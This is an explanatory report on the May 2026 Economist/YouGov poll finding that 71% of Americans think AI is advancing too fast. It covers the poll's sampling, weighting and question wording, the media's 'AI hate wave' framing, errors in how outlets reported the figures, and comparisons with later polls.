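# The "AI hate wave": how the press read the May 2026 poll in which 71% of Americans said AI is moving too fast

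## The May 2026 poll and the terms needed to read it

The Economist, a British weekly, sponsors a regular opinion poll of American adult citizens, which the polling company YouGov says it has conducted with the magazine for years. Most of the questions are about politics. The poll of May 9–11, 2026, had 63 numbered items (YouGov, 2026). Four are about artificial intelligence and about a dozen concern Donald Trump. Others deal with the war in Iran, the death penalty, guns, immigration, voting districts and the economy, and the last 18 record only information about the respondent.

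One of those four was a pace question, which asks whether AI is advancing too fast, at the right pace or too slowly. Of the 1,549 people in the sample, 71% chose too fast, 27% the right pace and 2% too slowly. The other three asked whether AI's economic gains would benefit everyone, how worried people were about jobs their families depend on, and whether they were optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society. The pollster, YouGov, opened its accompanying newsletter, *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* (2026), with the president's ratings and covered AI afterwards.

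The phrase "AI hate wave" comes from the headline of *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), which the American news site Axios published five days after the poll result came out. The phrase did not come from The Economist or YouGov.

### How YouGov finds its respondents

YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, rather than calling people at random. It gives them points for taking part. According to YouGov's *About our panel*, a short, simple survey earns 500 to 1,000 points, and an American member needs 25,000 points, or 25 to 50 such surveys, to claim a reward. People willing to do that are not a cross-section of the country. HuffPost, which ran its own polls with YouGov, told readers that the panel does not represent the US population.

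The company's remedy is what YouGov (2026) calls sample matching. It starts with a random sample of people from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large household survey. For the May poll, YouGov used the 2019 edition and stratified the draw, sampling separately within groups defined by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration. YouGov uses this "target sample" only as a list of profiles and does not poll the people in it. Because the draw was random, the list has roughly the same mix of people as the country.

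For each profile, YouGov then looks for the panel member who resembles it most. If the profile is a 52-year-old woman in Texas with some college education who is registered to vote, the ideal match is a panelist with all of those traits. Exact matches soon run out as the traits multiply, so YouGov scores closeness instead. It defines a distance d for each trait, multiplies it by a weight w that reflects how much the trait matters to the study, and adds up the results:

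D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

The panelist with the smallest D gets the place. A very large weight on one trait all but forces an exact match on it.

In May, 1,953 people started the survey. Of these, 181 gave up partway, and YouGov removed another 162 for rushing, failing attention checks or giving poor-quality data. That left 1,610 people, but the published results are based on 1,549. YouGov does not explain what happened to the other 61. Because it matches completed interviews to the list of profiles, these 61 were probably left over once every profile had a match.

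### Weighting

Even a matched sample has too many people from some groups and too few from others. YouGov corrects this by weighting, which means counting some respondents' answers as more than one person's and others' as less. It weighted the May poll by gender, age, race, education, region, voter registration, party identification as of November 2024, and turnout and vote in the last two presidential elections.

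Weighting lowered the share of registered voters from 91% of the sample (1,410 of 1,549 respondents) to 74%. The other 139 respondents therefore represent about a quarter of American adult citizens, and each counts, on average, as almost three respondents. Across the whole sample, the weights ranged from 0.052 to 6.612, so the most heavily weighted answer had about 127 times the influence of the least heavily weighted one.

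Matching and weighting can only correct for traits that YouGov has measured. The method assumes what statisticians call ignorability: among people with the same measured traits, those who join the panel would answer the survey, on average, as those who stay out of it would. YouGov considers this plausible in most cases because it matches on so many variables. But it acknowledges that it cannot match on computer use, because everyone on its panel has some experience with computers. This limit matters more for a poll about AI than for one about gun laws. The poll misses Americans who avoid computers altogether, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. Few of them probably think AI is moving too slowly, in which case the 71% figure would be slightly too low, but the poll's data cannot confirm this.

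Some pollsters avoid the problem by recruiting at random. NORC, a research organization based at the University of Chicago, picks households by chance for its AmeriSpeak panel and contacts them by mail, by telephone and in person. NORC says the panel is much better than opt-in panels, though it competes with them for business. The Associated Press's polls with NORC normally use AmeriSpeak, and one of them asked about AI's speed in October 2026. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". A majority therefore chose "too fast" without YouGov's panel, though the share was seven points below YouGov's figure. That gap could come from the recruiting, the wording or the five months between the polls.

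### Toplines and margins of error

A topline is the pollster's published list of questions, exactly as worded, with the overall percentages. News stories usually paraphrase the questions, so readers need the topline to check the wording. The May topline shows that the question about AI's pace had no "don't know" option for people without an opinion, which raises the percentages for the other answers.

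The topline also gives a margin of error of ±3.5 percentage points. This is the range within which a poll figure would usually fall from sampling chance alone, "usually" meaning by convention 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives a certain answer, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Pollsters quote the margin of error for p = 0.5, where it is widest. For a simple random sample of 1,549 people, it is 2.5 points. Weighting adds another point, because a sample is less precise when a few answers count for a great deal. A standard approximation multiplies the margin by √(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the weights around their average of one. YouGov reports s as 0.989, which gives a factor of 1.41 and a margin of 3.5 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 780 people.

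Sample size alone is therefore a poor guide to precision. YouGov (2026) reported a margin of error of ±3.3 points for its February 2026 sample of 1,551, which had two more people than the May sample. May's 1,410 registered voters have a smaller margin, ±3.2 points, than the full May sample because they exclude the heavily weighted unregistered respondents.

The formula gives the 71% a margin of about 3.2 points, or a range of roughly 68% to 74%, so sampling chance does not undermine the finding that most Americans chose "too fast". Chance matters more for comparisons. Two polls like this one have to differ by four or five points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the margin for one party's supporters, at fewer than 500 respondents, is around six points. The margin covers only sampling chance. An odd question or an unusual panel can skew a result by any amount without widening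 the margin.

### Data centers and AI

A data center is a building, often the size of a warehouse or larger, full of computers that store data and run programs for users elsewhere. Email, streaming video and bank records relied on data centers long before chatbots existed.

AI needs so many more data centers because its models require a lot of computation. The model behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers, and specialized chips have to do arithmetic with a large share of them to produce each fragment of a reply. They repeat this work for every question from every user. Training, the process that sets the numbers, can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The industry calls computing capacity "compute". The chips use a lot of electricity and turn it into heat, so the building also needs electricity for cooling.

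TIME (2026) cites a count of about 4,000 data centers in the United States and nearly 3,000 more on the way, though not all of them serve AI. They are also getting larger, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes them as increasingly needing "city-scale electricity". Data centers drew 4.1% of America's power at moments of peak demand in 2025, and the bank Goldman Sachs expects that share to reach 8.5% in 2027, according to The Economist's *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) quotes a forecast by the research firm BloombergNEF that data centers' power demand will reach 106 gigawatts by 2035. One gigawatt is about what a large nuclear reactor produces.

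These forecasts depend on companies finishing what they have announced. But they explain why news stories covered the AI poll alongside zoning disputes and electricity bills.

### The order of events in May 2026

- **May 6:** Heatmap, a news outlet that covers climate and energy, published its count of canceled data center projects, with a record number for the first quarter of 2026.
- **May 9–11:** YouGov interviewed its respondents online.
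- **May 12:** By this date YouGov had put its own account of the AI results on its website.
- **May 13:** The American magazine The Atlantic published an article on the same theme, The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026).
- **May 14:** The Economist published its editorial on an AI "jobs apocalypse", for the edition dated May 16.
- **May 17:** Axios published "An AI hate wave is here", citing both the poll and Heatmap's count.

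People were therefore already talking about a backlash before Axios gave it a stronger name. In its editorial, The Economist wrote that seven in ten Americans expect jobs to become harder to find because of AI. It is easy to mistake this for a comment on the magazine's own poll, but the poll's pace question asked something different. The editorial was the cover story only outside Britain, according to the magazine's newsletter; the British cover was about the troubles of the prime minister, Sir Keir Starmer. Six weeks later, the magazine put the backlash on the cover of its June 27 edition, with the same title as the lead editorial, "The AI backlash is only getting started" (The Economist, 2026).

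Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026) cites another 71%, from a May Gallup survey, as the share of Americans who opposed building a data center in their area. The match with YouGov's figure is a coincidence. A person can want AI to slow down without objecting to a data center nearby, or the reverse.

### Three questions about the "hate wave"

The Axios headline goes well beyond the finding that 71% of Americans think AI is moving too fast. It raises the questions of whether public opinion has turned against AI, whether that opinion amounts to hatred, and whether the causes named in the coverage explain it.

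In this report, "backlash" means a turn of public opinion against AI that also shows in what people do, such as protesting, voting or blocking projects. One poll cannot show such a turn, because detecting it requires asking similar samples the same question at different times. In its newsletter headline, YouGov described concern about AI as "remaining" high, which indicates a level rather than a rise.

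Hatred is a strong feeling, while saying that a technology is moving "too fast" is a mild criticism. Plenty of people could say it of something they use every day. By the autumn, Ortutay and Sanders noted, some of the people building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown themselves, and nobody would say those people hate AI.

The coverage named layoffs, electricity bills and data centers as the causes. For that explanation to hold, each must be real, on roughly the scale reported, and connected to what people think about the pace of AI. The May poll provides only limited evidence of that connection. It asked about worry over jobs, but none of its published questions mentions electricity bills or data centers, or asks the people who chose "too fast" for their reasons.

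## How news outlets turned the poll into a backlash story

YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) goes through the four AI questions and breaks down the answers by party, age and income. It never mentions hatred, a backlash, electricity bills or data centers. An early news report from May 14, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), kept the same tone and took the 71% as a sign of "unease". Axios published its headline three days later, and within the week other outlets were printing the 71% figure alongside the phrase "AI hate wave".

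### The argument in the Axios article

Axios opens its article with the claim that if AI were running for office, it would be losing in a landslide. It then states its thesis that a backlash is growing because people worry that AI will take their jobs, raise electricity rates, make the wealthy wealthier and hurt the environment.

Gloria Caulfield, a Florida real estate executive, told graduates at a commencement ceremony that AI "is the next Industrial Revolution", and the crowd booed. In an article about the incident, Axios wrote that she could have avoided the jeers by checking the polls, and cited a Gallup survey in which only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 said they felt hopeful about AI. The next day's newsletter version of the article (Axios, 2026) added a second ceremony, at the University of Arizona, where the audience booed Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and kept booing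 while he asked to be allowed to make his point.

Axios then gave the Economist/YouGov poll one sentence, reporting that over 70% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. It introduced the figures with the claim that "the disdain spans generations and political parties". The figures support the claim about parties, if "disdain" is a fair word for saying AI is moving too fast. Axios gave no figures from the poll for generations, although YouGov had published them. They range from 64% among adults under 30 to 79% among people 65 and older.

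Those age figures seem at odds with the students' booing. Adults under 30 were less likely than older adults to say AI is moving "too fast", and 33% were optimistic about its long-term effects, the highest share of any age group. But 60% were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on, compared with 51% of all adults. That worry may well explain the booing, but the 71% figure isn't evidence for it, because it measures opinion on the pace of AI rather than on jobs.

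Axios then reported that in other YouGov polling, negative views of AI had risen from 34% three years earlier to just over 50%. The word "wave" in the headline implies an increase, so the headline depends more on this trend than on the 71%. The newsletter kept the headline but omitted the trend.

The rest of the article is mostly about business. Axios reported that negative opinion had surprised executives at several leading AI companies. Asked about the polling, Rahul Vohra, whose company Superhuman Mail makes an AI-powered email assistant, said, "We don't really see that." Axios contrasted this with a count by Heatmap Pro, Heatmap's data service, showing that a record number of data centers were canceled in the first quarter of 2026 "amid resistance from communities". That wording doesn't specify how many were canceled because of the resistance.

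Two banks described the financial consequences. Morgan Stanley's analysts, in a note on the market risks of the midterm elections, called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint", above all on data center construction. Jefferies told clients that the setbacks were "sapping confidence" among investors. Both banks were assessing a risk to their clients' money, which a determined minority in the counties where data centers are planned could create as easily as nationwide opposition could. The notes are therefore better evidence that opposition was having effects than that it was widespread.

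Under "Reality check", Axios conceded that AI is bound to be a central part of American life in some form, and that opinion worldwide is more positive. In Stanford data, the share of respondents worldwide who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The average can improve while opinion in one country worsens, so this does not contradict the American figures, but it makes the hostility harder to explain by the technology alone. New York Times columnist Michelle Goldberg offered a political explanation on May 18. In a passage quoted in Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, she suggested that Americans seem to despise AI more than people elsewhere partly because they know their government is too "sclerotic" to handle it.

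Axios took only the 71% and the two party figures from the May poll. Its claims about young people's hopes, the trend, the cancellations and the investors rest on other evidence. The article cites no survey for the four worries in its thesis. Axios could have supported two of them with the same poll, in which 64% of respondents thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone and 51% were somewhat or very worried about jobs they rely on.

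### Who said "hate"

The Axios headline uses the word "hate", but the text below it does not. Earlier headlines had already made the word familiar by May, and the new part was "wave". Politico published "Americans Hate A.I. Which Party Will Benefit?" in late December 2025, as Yglesias (2026) noted in *I’m not convinced the “A.I. backlash” is real*. A Fortune (2026) headline on March 9 referred to people who "really hate AI". In April, Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) warned the companies that they might one day have to turn "AI haters into customers".

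TechRadar, a technology site, attached the phrase to the poll. Its article *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is…* opens with three bullet points. The first gives the 71% figure, and the last says that an "AI hate wave" is emerging "as communities fight back". The text then begins with "New Economist data", so anyone who stopped reading there would conclude that The Economist had found a hate wave. Much further down, the article credits the phrase to Axios and introduces it with "Separately". It also quotes Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics, who was discussing a different poll, by Quinnipiac University, and said nearly the opposite of the last bullet point: "Americans are not rejecting AI outright, but they are sending a warning."

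Others dropped the distinction between the poll and the phrase "AI hate wave". PJ Media's *America Hates AI and Politicians Are Lining Up to Exploit That* (2026) described a "genuine wave of 'AI hate'" two days after the Axios article. On May 20, Axios reporter Madison Mills told Detroit radio station WJR (2026) that any poll would show evidence of the hate wave ("it's literally pick your poll"). She first cited the YouGov poll, which she said showed that the overwhelming majority of people in every party "are not happy about AI".

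Overwhelming majorities in each party said AI is moving too fast, which is not quite the same as being unhappy with it. YouGov came closer to measuring happiness when it asked whether people felt optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term effects. It found pessimism among 59% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 46% of Republicans. Pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one overall, but many respondents were neither.

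Mills also said that AI was polling worse than the Democratic Party, the war in Iran and the immigration enforcement agency ICE. The likely source is an NBC News poll from March, which measured net favorability, the share with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. Brian Solis (2026), a technology analyst, reports that AI's score of −20 was worse than ICE's, but slightly better than the Democratic Party's and far better than Iran's −53. The Fortune headline, that people hated AI "but not as much as Iran—or Democrats", had the order right.

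Her broader point has more support. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*, a compilation from the same month, collects surveys in which Americans oppose data centers nearby, distrust AI in general and dislike the people building it. Someone who doubted the YouGov question would still have to explain those results. But the surveys measure different attitudes, and "hate" is a strong word to cover all of them.

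### Errors in repeating the figures

The clearest mistake appeared on Dataconomy, another technology site, on May 19. In *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*, Çelebi (2026) wrote that 51% of respondents in the YouGov poll thought AI was evolving faster than they had expected. That figure came from Quinnipiac, and the May poll did not ask the question. Çelebi also credited Quinnipiac with two results that TechRadar had attributed to an earlier Economist/YouGov poll: that 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and that only 35% trusted it.

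The confusion probably began with TechRadar's article, which has the same figures in much the same order. Both articles put the share of lower-income families worried about their jobs at 55%, while YouGov's account has 56%. TechRadar attributed the 51% correctly in its text, but its first bullet point runs the 71% and the 51% together without naming either pollster, so anyone working from the bullet would naturally assume both came from one poll. Someone who quickly checked YouGov's page might still have missed the error, because the May poll also has two results of 51%, for pessimism about AI's long-term effects and for worry about jobs.

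TechRadar made a less visible error when it wrote that the YouGov poll had found people worried about whether governments and regulators could keep up with AI. None of the poll's AI questions concerned government. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% had said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

These slips put real numbers in the wrong poll but did little harm to the general picture. The newsletter AI Weekly, however, changed the meaning of an answer when it turned "too fast" into "want AI slowdown". Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could want faster lawmaking or better retraining instead of a slowdown.

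WJR reported that 51% of adults were "slightly or very worried" about AI replacing workers. That figure combines the very worried and the somewhat worried; adding the slightly worried brings it to 76%. The question was also about jobs that respondents and their families depend on, not workers in general.

The coverage was least accurate about young people. Semafor's *AI skepticism grows among US youth* reported that the backlash was growing "especially among young people" and then cited the poll figure, rounded down to 70%, without naming the pollster. But young adults were the least critical on the pace question. PJ Media repeated Axios' figure of just over 50% for negative views of AI and added that it was 70% among people under 30, a number not in the Axios article. It may be a garbled version of the "over 70%" of all adults who said "too fast".

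Axios also reused its own paragraph. *The AI backlash is growing in Oregon and beyond* (2026), a local edition from May 21, still described the poll as "released this week" nine days after YouGov put the result online.

### The Economist's two covers

The Economist's May cover editorial, "Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse", does not cite the 71%, although the poll bears the magazine's name. Its only survey figures, given without naming the pollsters, are the seven in ten who expect AI to make work harder to find and the nearly one-third of Americans who fear for their own jobs. The first figure is closer to the 70% in Quinnipiac's poll who expected fewer job opportunities than to the 63% in the magazine's own earlier poll. The second is unlikely to come from the May poll, in which half of respondents were at least somewhat worried about jobs in their family.

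The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), a companion article in the same issue, opens with other surveys. In one, the average American put the chance of losing their job within five years at 22%, higher than during the financial crisis of 2007–09. In another, nearly one in five workers thought AI or automation was likely to replace them.

The editorial also treated the backlash as a future risk, which fits badly with the idea that the magazine was announcing a revolt. It found no evidence yet that AI was destroying many jobs, but said even a small number of layoffs "could provoke" a backlash and called the fury over data centers a hint of what might come. Its precedent was the "China shock". Perhaps 2 million Americans lost their jobs to Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011, no more than are laid off in a typical month, yet the losses helped Donald Trump win office and led to the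 highest tariffs since the 1930s. The editorial concluded that governments should act early.

In the same week, the publication whose name appeared beside the 71% in many headlines argued that it would be unwise for governments to slow AI down, although readers might take the figure as support for doing so. It preferred taxes on unusually high profits, land and natural resources, along with insurance for workers whose wages fall, and it was open to some public ownership of AI companies.

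By late June, The Economist had changed its emphasis. Its June 27 cover on the backlash showed a robot with a spear through its head, according to Platformer. The issue's table of contents also lists an article called "Democrats and Republicans agree: AI is scary". Although "scary" and "backlash" are strong words, neither means hatred.

### A story older than the poll

Several large publications ran backlash stories within two weeks of one another, and at least one story came out too early to use the poll. David Wallace-Wells published "A.I. Populism Is Here. And No One Is Ready" in The New York Times on May 8, the day before YouGov began its interviews. The excerpts in New Savanna's blog post *The populist backlash against A.I. is accelerating* (2026) mention jobs and data centers but give more weight to the power of AI companies. Wallace-Wells argued that many Americans had come to see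 the largest of these companies as the new face of oligarchy, with five companies under five people controlling a technology that everyone else would have to live with.

Five days later, Lila Shroff's article in The Atlantic described a coalition that ran from the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told Shroff that, based on "the history of technology over the last 20 years", many Americans are not convinced that they will be among the winners. On that account, people were suspicious of AI partly because of what social media and smartphones had done.

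The Wall Street Journal's May 19 article, "The American Rebellion Against AI Is Gaining Steam", listed causes closest to those Axios gave. Its opening, which Dawn's *Data points* (2026) reprints in adapted form, names energy prices, fear of layoffs and parents' worries about schools and children's mental health. It refers to "one poll after another in recent weeks" without singling one out. The reporters also described protests, election results that the anger had swayed, and isolated violence, including a Molotov cocktail that a man allegedly threw at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Entrepreneur's summary of the article, *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI*, added that pollsters considered the speed of the shift unprecedented.

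The theme was already a year old. In June 2025 Wired asked whether a backlash had begun and suggested that opinion would shift again once large numbers of workers felt more threatened, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Has an AI Backlash Begun?* In February 2026 the foreign policy scholar Rebecca Lissner named disappearing jobs, rising electricity bills and data centers as causes, as Axios would in May, in a TIME opinion article, *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America* (Lissner, 2026). She had gathered more than 300 Americans from 29 states to talk about their country's role in the world and found that they wanted to talk about AI. The group was not a random sample, but the story is more telling than most anecdotes because Lissner had not set out to ask about AI. At the end of April the Miami Herald reprinted a New York Times report on critics of AI from Bannon to Sanders,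 many of whom said they were not Luddites and wanted regulation, or at least a debate.

So when YouGov published its result on May 12, it fit a story journalists already had. They also had far more polls to choose from than before. Lissner had called polling on AI "remarkably sparse" in February, but by May The Wall Street Journal could cite many polls. The wave may seem sudden partly because pollsters are asking about AI more often, which gives news outlets more occasions to report the same discontent.

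### Writers who doubted the backlash

Skeptics had been disputing the backlash story since the winter. Eric Levitz of Vox responded to the Politico article within days, in a column that survives in excerpt as QOSHE's *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (2025). Matthew Yglesias followed in February in his newsletter, Slow Boring. His subtitle summarizes the objection: "Data center skeptics are worried about local impacts, not A.I." If that is right, canceled projects are poor evidence of hostility to the technology, because neighbors might also fight a warehouse with the same size, noise and power use. The objection does not apply to the 71% figure, which measured opinion about the pace of AI rather than about data centers.

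A different objection circulated in early May. *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted part of a tweet claiming that Americans outside the tech bubble "really don't care about AI yet". A survey had ranked AI 29th among the issues that mattered to them. The writer argued that Americans had been negative about social media for ten years, with protests and a shooting at YouTube's headquarters, but no meaningful political action had followed. The writer concluded that negative answers about AI were to be expected and were a weak guide to what people would do.

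The social media comparison is a good one, but a ranking doesn't show change over time. Three weeks earlier, *AI populism's warning shots* (Sun, 2026) had said that AI was gaining importance among American voters faster than any other issue. An issue that starts near the bottom can rise fastest and still rank low. AI had not risen very far by the start of June, when *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 6% of registered voters put it among their top two issues.

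The tweet that Marginal Revolution reproduced also predicted that real populist backlash would come when unemployment moved by about two percentage points and people blamed AI. The Economist, with the China shock in mind, said that far fewer job losses might be enough to cause one.

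## What the 71% figure measures

YouGov asked, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" It offered three answers: "It's moving too fast", "It's moving at the right pace" and "It's moving too slowly", and 71% chose the first.

Although the question begins with "How do you feel", all three answers are judgments about speed. They don't record how strongly a person holds the view, so someone who would like AI companies to slow down a little counts the same as someone who wants them to stop. The question doesn't define AI either, so one respondent might have been thinking of chatbots and another of fake videos or military drones.

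The same poll asked about dislike of Donald Trump, but not of AI. When YouGov asked whether people liked or disliked Trump as a person, 46% chose "dislike a lot" and 8% chose "dislike somewhat". A similar question about AI would have directly tested whether "hate wave" was accurate.

If the topline lists the questions in the order they were asked, the pace question came right after one on affirmative action and before the other three about AI. It would then have been well placed in one respect, because no earlier question would have made people think of lost jobs.

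The question's main weakness is that it had no "don't know" option. 34% answered "not sure" one item earlier, on affirmative action, and 24% did three items later, on AI's long-term impact. It is hard to believe that everybody had a firm view about the pace of AI.

### A second poll with a don't-know option

YouGov returned to the subject less than three weeks later, in the Economist poll of May 29–June 1. This time it asked 1,604 adult citizens, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" and let them answer "don't know".

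| Answer | May 9–11 | May 29–June 1 | May 29–June 1, leaving out the don't-knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast / too quickly | 71% | 65% | 74% |
| Right pace | 27% | 22% | 25% |
| Too slowly | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Don't know | not offered | 12% | – |

The 71% and the later poll's 65% are not directly comparable because they have different bases. The 65% is a share of all respondents, only 88% of whom gave an opinion. Among those who did, the share was 74% (65 divided by 88), which is three points above the 71%, a rise that chance could easily explain. Without this adjustment, the share appears to fall by six points, and the fall looks statistically significant because the margin of error for the difference is about 4.6 points.

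The 74% assumes that the people who answered "don't know" would have split like everyone else if forced to choose, which they might not have. If all of them had chosen "about the right pace", the figure would have stayed at 65% and the rise to 71% in May would be genuine. If all had chosen "too quickly", it would have reached 77%. To match the May result, half of the 12% would have had to choose "too quickly" and most of the others "about the right pace". That split is believable, so the two polls are compatible with nobody having changed their mind.

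When an online survey doesn't offer "don't know" as an answer, people without an opinion usually seem to choose a side anyway. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien asked 4,810 American adults in late 2022 whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Everyone could skip questions, but only a random half were also offered "don't know". People in that half said they didn't know, or skipped, 15% of the time. The others skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions.

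The share of people who say they have no answer depends on the subject. Elkjær and Wlezien found that when people had that option, 38.5% chose it on the estate tax and 20% on capital gains tax. On the six other issues, which included abortion and border security, about 6% to 13% did. The 12% for the pace of AI falls within that range, so Americans appear to have found that question much easier than the ones about taxes.

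Offering a don't-know option lowered average support for the eight policies from 67.3% to 58.8%. But among people who gave an opinion, the balance between support and opposition moved by only about one point on average, which could be chance. This is the best reason to leave out the don't-knows when comparing the two YouGov polls. It also means the May format raised the headline number without necessarily distorting the ratio of critics to satisfied people.

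Pollsters have a case for omitting the option. As Elkjær and Wlezien explain, an influential 2002 study argued that offering it mostly gives people with real opinions an excuse not to work them out. Some of the 12% may well have a mild view that they would have discovered if they had thought for a few more seconds.

Pew Research Center ran similar experiments and found that adding a don't-know option mainly reduces the share of people who give milder answers. When Pew asked Australians to rate China's universities, 47% called them average without a "not sure" option and 33% did with one, while the other ratings changed little. When it asked Americans how much confidence they had in India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, adding the option "never heard of this person" lowered the two moderate answers by 14 and 17 points and barely changed the two strongest.

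The share choosing "right pace", the mildest answer to the pace question, fell from 27% to 22% between the two polls. That is a drop of almost a fifth, compared with about a twelfth for "too fast". The differences are small and could be due to chance, but they suggest that the missing option inflated "right pace" proportionally more than "too fast".

Besides the don't-know option, the wording and order of the questions changed. The later question names both extremes, "too quickly" and "too slowly", and gives the middle option only in the list of answers. It also came after a question about whether AI can think and reason better than humans. YouGov called the May question only "similar". To isolate the effect of one change, a pollster would have to put each version to a random half of the same sample. Still, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*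 (2026) gives almost the same figures for February, with 63% saying "too quickly" and 16% unsure. Leaving out the unsure raises the 63% to 75%.

### Sampling error and the gap between the parties

The poll's sample is only as precise as 780 random interviews. That is enough for the overall figure of 71%, but much less adequate for the comparison Axios printed between Democrats (77%) and Republicans (68%).

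Democrats made up 29% of the weighted sample and Republicans 31%. If weighting costs both groups the same precision as it costs the whole sample, they are worth about 227 and 243 interviews. The margin of error for the gap between them is then

1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23/227 + 0.68 × 0.32/243) = 0.080

or 8 points. The gap is 9 points, so it only just exceeds its own margin, and the real difference could be anywhere from 1 point to 17. Rounding alone could bring the gap down to about 8.

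In the later YouGov poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said "too quickly", while 20% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said "about the right pace". Among people who chose one of these two answers, 78% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said "too quickly", which is close to the May result. Finding nearly the same gap in two separate samples makes it more likely that Democrats are somewhat more critical, though most people in both parties said "too quickly".

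The results for independents show how much a don't-know option can change a comparison between groups. The share of independents who said AI is moving too fast fell from 69% in May to 59% in the later poll, which made them look like the least critical of the three groups. But only 19% said "about the right pace". Almost all of the remaining 22% didn't know, compared with 9% or less in either party. Without that 22%, the share of independents who said "too fast" rises to 76%, almost level with Democrats.

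Polls are also often less accurate than their margins of error imply. Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compared 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23% missed by more than the theoretical margin, when only 5% should have. Some of that excess arises because Morris used the formula for simple random samples, which leaves out the error that weighting adds, and because election pollsters have to guess who will vote. The 71% figure can't be checked this way, because there is no official count of how many Americans think AI is moving too fast.

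In Morris's data, 5% of the polling errors were nearly twice the theoretical margin or more. An error of that relative size would move the 71% by about four points, which would still leave a large majority. The nine-point gap between the parties is much more vulnerable to such an error.

### Shared gains, family jobs and optimism

YouGov next asked how likely it was that AI would "create economic gains that benefit everyone". Only 8% thought it very likely and 28% somewhat likely, while 24% said slightly unlikely and 39% very unlikely. Someone who expects AI to make most Americans richer could still answer "unlikely", because the question asks about everyone. The scale also slightly favors negative answers, because "slightly unlikely" is a weaker commitment than "somewhat likely" and so is easier to choose for someone near the middle.

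Republicans and Democrats largely agree that AI is moving too fast, but they differ more on whether the economic gains will be shared. YouGov reports that 48% of Democrats called shared gains very unlikely, compared with 40% of independents and 31% of Republicans. The 17-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is well beyond what chance would produce in samples of this size.

Respondents divided almost evenly when asked about the jobs they and their families depend on: 25% were very worried, 26% somewhat worried, 25% slightly worried and 24% not worried at all. The total who were worried is 76% if "slightly worried" is included and 51% if it isn't. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March poll that offered two concerned answers and two unconcerned ones. In that poll, only 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their own jobs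 obsolete, even though 70% of all adults expected fewer job opportunities.

The 30% and YouGov's 51% are compatible, because a worker who feels safe may worry about a spouse or a daughter, and YouGov also asked people who don't work. But the difference makes it risky to describe the 51% as Americans who fear losing their own jobs. Among families earning under $50,000 a year, 56% were at least somewhat worried, compared with 47% of those earning more. That gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about seven points.

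The last AI question was whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about the technology's long-term impact on society. Of those polled, 51% were pessimistic, 25% were optimistic and 24% were not sure. The 51% and the 71% are not directly comparable, because people could avoid taking sides on this question but not on the one about pace. Among those who did take a side, 67% were pessimistic. Much of the gap between the two figures may therefore come from the different answer choices.

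Even so, some of the people who said AI is moving too fast did not say they were pessimistic about it. If 71% said "too fast" and 49% were either optimistic or unsure, the two shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of all respondents must be in both groups. That is more than a quarter of those who said "too fast". The true proportion is probably higher, because 20% is the smallest possible overlap.

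### Age

The 15-point gap on the pace question between adults under 30 (64%) and those 65 and older (79%) is larger than its margin of error of about 10 points, so the evidence for an age difference is stronger than the evidence for a party difference.

Young adults were the most hopeful that everyone would gain from AI. YouGov found that 45% of them thought this was at least somewhat likely, compared with less than a third of people 45 and over. But 60% of young adults were also somewhat or very worried about jobs in their family, compared with about 49% of people 30 and over.

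This fits poorly with the idea that fear for jobs explains the 71%. The age group most worried about jobs was the least likely to say AI is moving too fast, and the group most likely to say so includes many retired people. Older people can worry about their children's jobs, and the question allowed for that by mentioning family. Within every age group, the people most worried about jobs may still be the most likely to say "too fast", with something else raising the figure among older people.

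The 60% is based on the equivalent of about 160 interviews, so its margin of error is nearly eight points. Other surveys conflict on young adults' views. Quinnipiac University found that 81% of Generation Z adults, those born from 1997 on, expected AI to reduce job opportunities, the highest share of any generation. In a YouGov poll for CBS News (2026), conducted May 13–15, adults under 30 were the least likely to expect fewer jobs, at 57%, compared with 65% of all adults.

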